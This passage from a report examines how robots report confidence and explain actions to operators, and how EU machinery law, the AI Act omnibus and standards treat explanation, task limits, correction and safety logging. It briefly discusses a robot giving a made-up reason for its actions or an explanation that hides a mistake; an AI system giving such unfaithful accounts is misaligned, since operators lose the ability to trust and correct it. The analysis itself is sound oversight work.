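Explanations can also make a robot seem more capable than it is. In an online study for *REX* (2024), a robot either did nothing about a problem or repaired it and explained the repair. People found the robot more useful and acceptable when it made the repair, and some commented that the explanation helped them understand what it was doing. The explanations also let people see the repair as deliberate rather than as a malfunction. This helps if the repair is correct, but the same explanation could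 hide a mistake. Comparing this robot with one that did nothing can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the repair, or show whether people would have rejected a bad repair.

People can also trust themselves too much. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) studied 27 people who supervised an exploring robot and could intervene. Among the 19 who rated their confidence in intervening, novices averaged 7.0, experts 6.8 and people with intermediate experience 4.2. But novices' interventions led to worse results than those of experienced participants, and in some scenarios to worse results than leaving the robot alone. Even an accurate warning from a robot could therefore make the result worse if it prompts a novice to intervene.

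### What makes a report useful

*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (2022) treats the robot's self-assessment, its communication of that assessment and the person's understanding as separate stages that each need their own measures. People can misjudge a robot's proficiency if it reports a good estimate vaguely, or if the estimate itself is wrong, even when the report is clear.

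People tend to follow the confidence reports they get, so a hospital should check the robot's reports against its trip records to see how well calibrated they are before showing them to staff. If the reports are little better than random, staff would do better without them.

The wording of a confidence report also needs a fixed meaning. Conlon and colleagues used the same five labels in the 2022 experiment and the 2024 demonstration, but with different boundaries. If both scales run from 0 to 1, a score of 0.8 is "good" in the experiment and "very good" in the demonstration. A nurse could not learn from either label how often the robot will be late. "On time for about 8 trips in 10, with a 100-second deadline" is longer, but she can compare it with what the ward needs and later check whether it was true.

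The robot should also send a new report if its chances change during the trip. But frequent updates burden someone with other work, especially if most of them don't affect her decision. If she would send the robot at any confidence above 70%, it should interrupt her for a fall from 75% to 65% but not for one from 95% to 90%. It also has to warn her while she can still get the medicine to the ward another way.

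How much detail an explanation should include depends on what the person can do. A supervisor deciding whether to send the robot or cancel the trip may need only the chance of success. A helper needs to know the cause of the problem and needs a description of the object she has to move. A teacher needs to know which part of the task the robot doesn't understand. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm names the feature it is unsure about, such as a laptop, before asking a person for demonstrations. If the robot reported only that it was 40% confident, the teacher would have to guess what to demonstrate.

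### How far the results apply to workplaces and homes

Most of these experiments took place on a screen. Online participants can be more varied than a typical student sample, and those in the 155-person study were 23 to 77 years old. But they did short tasks without other demands on their attention, and risked only a small bonus. A nurse might read a robot's report less carefully when several patients need her, or step in sooner because a mistake could hurt someone.

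Intervention was also unusually effective in the 155-person study. Debris affected the robot only when it was driving itself, so a person who took over removed one of the main hazards. In a real building, the person might be worse than the robot at steering through a doorway, especially over a delayed video link.

Failures are also likely to be rarer in daily use. If a robot fails on 2% of its trips, a nurse has a 36% chance of seeing no failures in her first 50 trips. She would have little evidence about whether its warnings were accurate, and could easily start approving every trip out of habit. But staff who work with the same robot for months may learn its weaknesses, which participants in a short experiment can't do as well.

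The results on requests for help could also change in either direction outside the study. Ekpo and colleagues didn't allow questions, but a real helper could ask which cupboard the robot meant. Their participants had agreed to help, whereas a hospital visitor could walk past. At home, the only person available may be unable to reach the object or lift the robot, however clear its request is.

A hospital could test its robot's reports by hiding them on a random selection of low-risk trips. Staff would decide as usual, and the hospital would compare late deliveries and needless interventions with and without the reports. When staff cancelled a trip, the hospital could sometimes send the robot anyway with an empty tray to learn whether it would have succeeded.

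## What the law and safety standards require

From January 20, 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require manufacturers to make certain robots sold in the EU communicate what they are about to do and why. It replaces a directive from 2006. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published after the latest amendments, confirms the date. Those amendments concern AI but do not change the wording of the clauses discussed here. A further proposed amendment, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), deals with digitalisation and common specifications.

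The Regulation covers most powered machines with moving parts, including the hospital robot. If the hospital builds the robot for its own use, it takes on the manufacturer's duties. The Regulation excludes cars that come under EU vehicle law. It also excludes some household appliances, so a robot made for the home may not be covered.

### Telling operators what the robot will do and why

Section 1.1.6(g) of Annex III applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such a machine to respond to people appropriately and to communicate its planned actions, "such as what it is going to do and ...", to operators in a way they can understand.

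This clause is one of several ergonomic principles for reducing the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress. An operator is anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A nurse who loads the medicine and sends the robot off is probably an operator, but a visitor in the corridor is not. Other clauses protect visitors. For example, if neither the operator nor the control system can make sure the danger zone is empty, the machine has to give a warning before it starts and give people time to get away.

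The clause covers only planned actions. It doesn't require the robot to explain its past actions, explain why it didn't choose another route, or report its confidence.

A robot with an explicit planner could comply fairly easily, for example by announcing, "I'm taking the corridor because it's usually six seconds faster." The engineers would mainly have to decide which steps to announce and how to word them. They also have to keep the messages short, because another section requires the information needed to control a machine to be easy to understand and not so extensive that it overloads the operator.

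A VLA that doesn't write out its reasoning can announce much less about its plans. It may plan only a second of movement at a time, and repeating the nurse's instruction back to her would not tell her how the robot will carry it out. A reasoning VLA could display its text, but the text does not communicate its planned actions if its movements don't match.

It is less clear whether the "why" has to be faithful, meaning that it states the actual cause of the behaviour. In ordinary language, a made-up reason doesn't tell anyone why a robot is acting. However, the clause appears in a list of ways to reduce stress, and its only explicit standard for the message is that operators can understand it. A made-up reason might reduce stress and be easy to understand. The words "such as" also make the "why" an example of what to communicate, so a manufacturer could argue that a brief reason, or in some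 cases none, is enough.

Manufacturers can also appeal to the state of the art, because the Machinery Regulation requires a machine only to come as close as possible to any objective that current technology can't meet. The maker of a VLA could argue that nobody can yet establish the full reason for its movements. An authority might reply that the manufacturer could have used an explicit planner to choose the steps. The general principles don't specify whether to judge a robot against other VLAs or against any design that could do the same job.

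### Which robots count as self-evolving

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers machines that keep changing their own behaviour after they enter service. On a broad reading, it also covers machines that learned their behaviour in training and no longer change.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, favours the broad reading. It argues that a learned system remains unpredictable after training stops, so most machine-learning components would count, including pre-trained neural networks. This opinion is not official, and Intertek sells assurance services for AI.

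The text better supports the narrow reading. The Machinery Regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, describe machines that can learn new actions and become more autonomous. The Regulation also calls for manufacturers to assess risks from an "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its lifecycle. A VLA with fixed weights doesn't evolve in this sense unless somebody updates it. The Regulation's list of safety components also refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", a qualification that would add little if all machine learning were self-evolving.

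But under the narrow reading, the hospital's planner might be covered if it updates its blockage rate from trip records, because it changes its own behaviour, even though anyone can inspect the new figure. Oddly, a VLA that nobody fully understands might be exempt from the same duties because its weights are fixed. The delivery robot that Basich and colleagues designed would be more clearly covered, because it learns when it can act without a person's approval.

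Manufacturers can't expect technical standards to settle whether the clauses cover VLA robots. In its *Draft standardisation request* (2024), the European Commission tells the standards bodies not to define legally relevant terms that the Regulation leaves undefined. The Commission is also preparing a guide to the Regulation, but it won't be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that experts had endorsed four chapters of the Commission's guide by November 2026, while the parts on AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished. With the Regulation about to apply, the cautious choice for manufacturers is to assume that the clauses do cover these robots.

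### Staying within a defined task and movement space

Section 1.2.1 requires that the control system of a self-evolving machine never cause it to act "beyond its defined task and movement space". For the hospital robot, the task might be delivering medicine, and the space might be the pharmacy, the ward and the two routes between them. The manufacturer must determine the machine's limits in its risk assessment, which covers the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse.

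With an explicit planner, engineers can leave tasks and places that aren't permitted out of the planning model. The robot could still stray if a wheel slips or its position estimate is wrong, so it also needs a program that checks its movements. The same kind of program can keep a robot controlled by a VLA inside the permitted space, whatever movement the network outputs.

Limiting which tasks a VLA attempts is harder. Even if the robot stays in the corridor, it may try to carry a cup of hot coffee if a visitor asks it to. Engineers could restrict it to a list of approved instructions, but the VLA might still respond to an approved instruction with the wrong action.

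A manufacturer could instead define the task broadly, such as "helping hospital staff". The robot would then rarely exceed its task, but the risk assessment would have to cover the hazards of everything that help might involve. An action within the defined task could also still be unsafe, such as giving medicine to the wrong patient.

This clause doesn't require a robot to estimate its own competence, because a separate program can enforce the boundary. Two other provisions come closer to a duty to report limits. An unsupervised machine must be able to give a warning by sound or light if a fault in it could endanger people. The instructions for use must also describe the risks that remain despite the manufacturer's precautions. Neither would require the robot to tell a nurse that it has an 80% chance of arriving on time.

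Section 1.2.1 also restricts what a machine may learn. It forbids changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes that the machine generates itself. Suppose the hospital robot learns that people usually step aside for it. It may not then shorten its 2.62 m separation distance if doing so could put someone in danger.

People must also be able to correct a self-evolving machine at all times to keep it safe. A planning model is simple to correct, but retraining a VLA takes longer and may change other behaviour. The manufacturer would probably need a quicker remedy for a VLA, such as a stricter limit on the machine's movements.

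### What the robot has to record

For self-evolving machines, section 1.2.1 requires manufacturers to make it possible to record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of software-based safety systems. The data must remain available for one year after collection. The hospital robot would therefore have to record why its safety filter braked, but not why its planner preferred the corridor, unless that choice was part of a safety function. The same condition applies to a VLA's written reasoning about which cup to pick up.

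The clause doesn't specify how detailed the record has to be, which greatly affects how much storage it needs. If the filter makes 10 checks a second for eight hours a day, it makes 288,000 checks a day. At 100 bytes per check, a year of records would take up about 10.5 gigabytes. Adding a 200-kilobyte camera image to each check would raise the total to about 21 terabytes.

The small record may be enough for a simple filter, because anyone with the distance, the speed and the proposed command can recalculate whether the robot should have braked. If a neural network detects people for the filter, investigators can learn little about the decision from an entry that reads "no person detected". They could reproduce the mistake with the image and the exact version of the network, but they might still not know why the network missed someone. If a VLA performed the safety function itself, they might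 also need the random noise from which it generated the movement.

The one-year record is only for demonstrating compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the clause doesn't give an injured patient or the hospital a right to see it. Separately, the control systems of all machines under the Regulation, self-evolving or not, must keep a log of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. If an authority begins investigating a collision 18 months after it happens, it should be able to find out which software the robot was using, but the manufacturer may already have deleted the record of the robot's decision.

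Some self-evolving safety systems also need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU law. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) advise these bodies to assess only the embedded safety system, not the whole machine. If a VLA chooses the cups and a separate system prevents collisions, the notified body may never examine how the VLA chooses.

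### How the AI omnibus changed the rules for machinery

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including some that serve as safety components in machines. The requirements include record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. Users must be able to interpret a system's output, and the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limitations and to stop it. This is closer to robot self-assessment than anything in the two machinery clauses, but it doesn't require the system to estimate its own limits.

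The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, stopped most of these requirements from applying directly to machinery when it took effect on July 27, 2026. The Commission must instead add health and safety requirements reflecting them to the Machinery Regulation. These additions must apply by August 2, 2028, when the AI Act's own requirements for high-risk AI in other products start. However, the Machinery Regulation may apply without the additions for up to 18 months. EUROGIP says the change reorganises duties rather than removing them, but cautions that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

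The omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI that only automates a task, improves performance or makes a product more convenient doesn't perform a safety function. A program that only picks the faster corridor probably wouldn't perform one. But a component also counts if its failure endangers people's health or safety, so a VLA that selects patients' medicine might still qualify.

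### Voluntary standards and rules for automated vehicles

Technical standards are normally voluntary, but EU authorities presume that a machine built to a "harmonised" standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. Manufacturers can use other methods, but they must then show that those methods meet the requirements. In August 2026, EUROGIP reported that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Machinery Regulation. Until they are, manufacturers of high-risk AI can rely on standards harmonised under the AI Act.

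Other standards and rules deal with explanation or limits. IEEE 7001, from 2021, covers the transparency of autonomous systems. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 25785-1, still in preparation, covers robots that must actively balance, such as two-legged robots. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can keep themselves in a lane while a driver remains available.

| Document | Explanation | Limits | Status |
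|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Levels of transparency for users, investigators and other groups | People can learn how the system would act in a given situation | Voluntary |
| ISO 10218 | Focuses on physical safety, not reasons | Safe stops, and limits on speed, force and distance from people | Voluntary |
| ISO 25785-1 | Focuses on physical safety, not reasons | Has to address falls, since cutting the power can make the robot topple | In preparation |
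| UN Regulation No. 157 | The car signals when the driver has to take over | The car brings itself to a safe stop if the driver doesn't respond | Binding for cars approved under it |

IEEE 7001 has the most demanding provisions on explanation. At its higher levels, users can ask a system why it has just done something or what it would do in another situation, neither of which section 1.1.6(g) requires. Its definition of transparency also requires honest information relevant to the causes of behaviour, which would rule out an invented reason.

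Standards for humanoid robots are less developed. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards had not been adapted quickly enough to keep up with the technology.

Rules for automated vehicles are stricter about recognising limits. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 requires fully automated vehicles to recognise when they are reaching the edge of their operational design domain and to bring themselves to a minimal risk condition. The regulation is binding for vehicles approved under it, but it doesn't apply to hospital robots. A hospital could require the same protection in its purchase contract, along with a chosen level of transparency from IEEE 7001.
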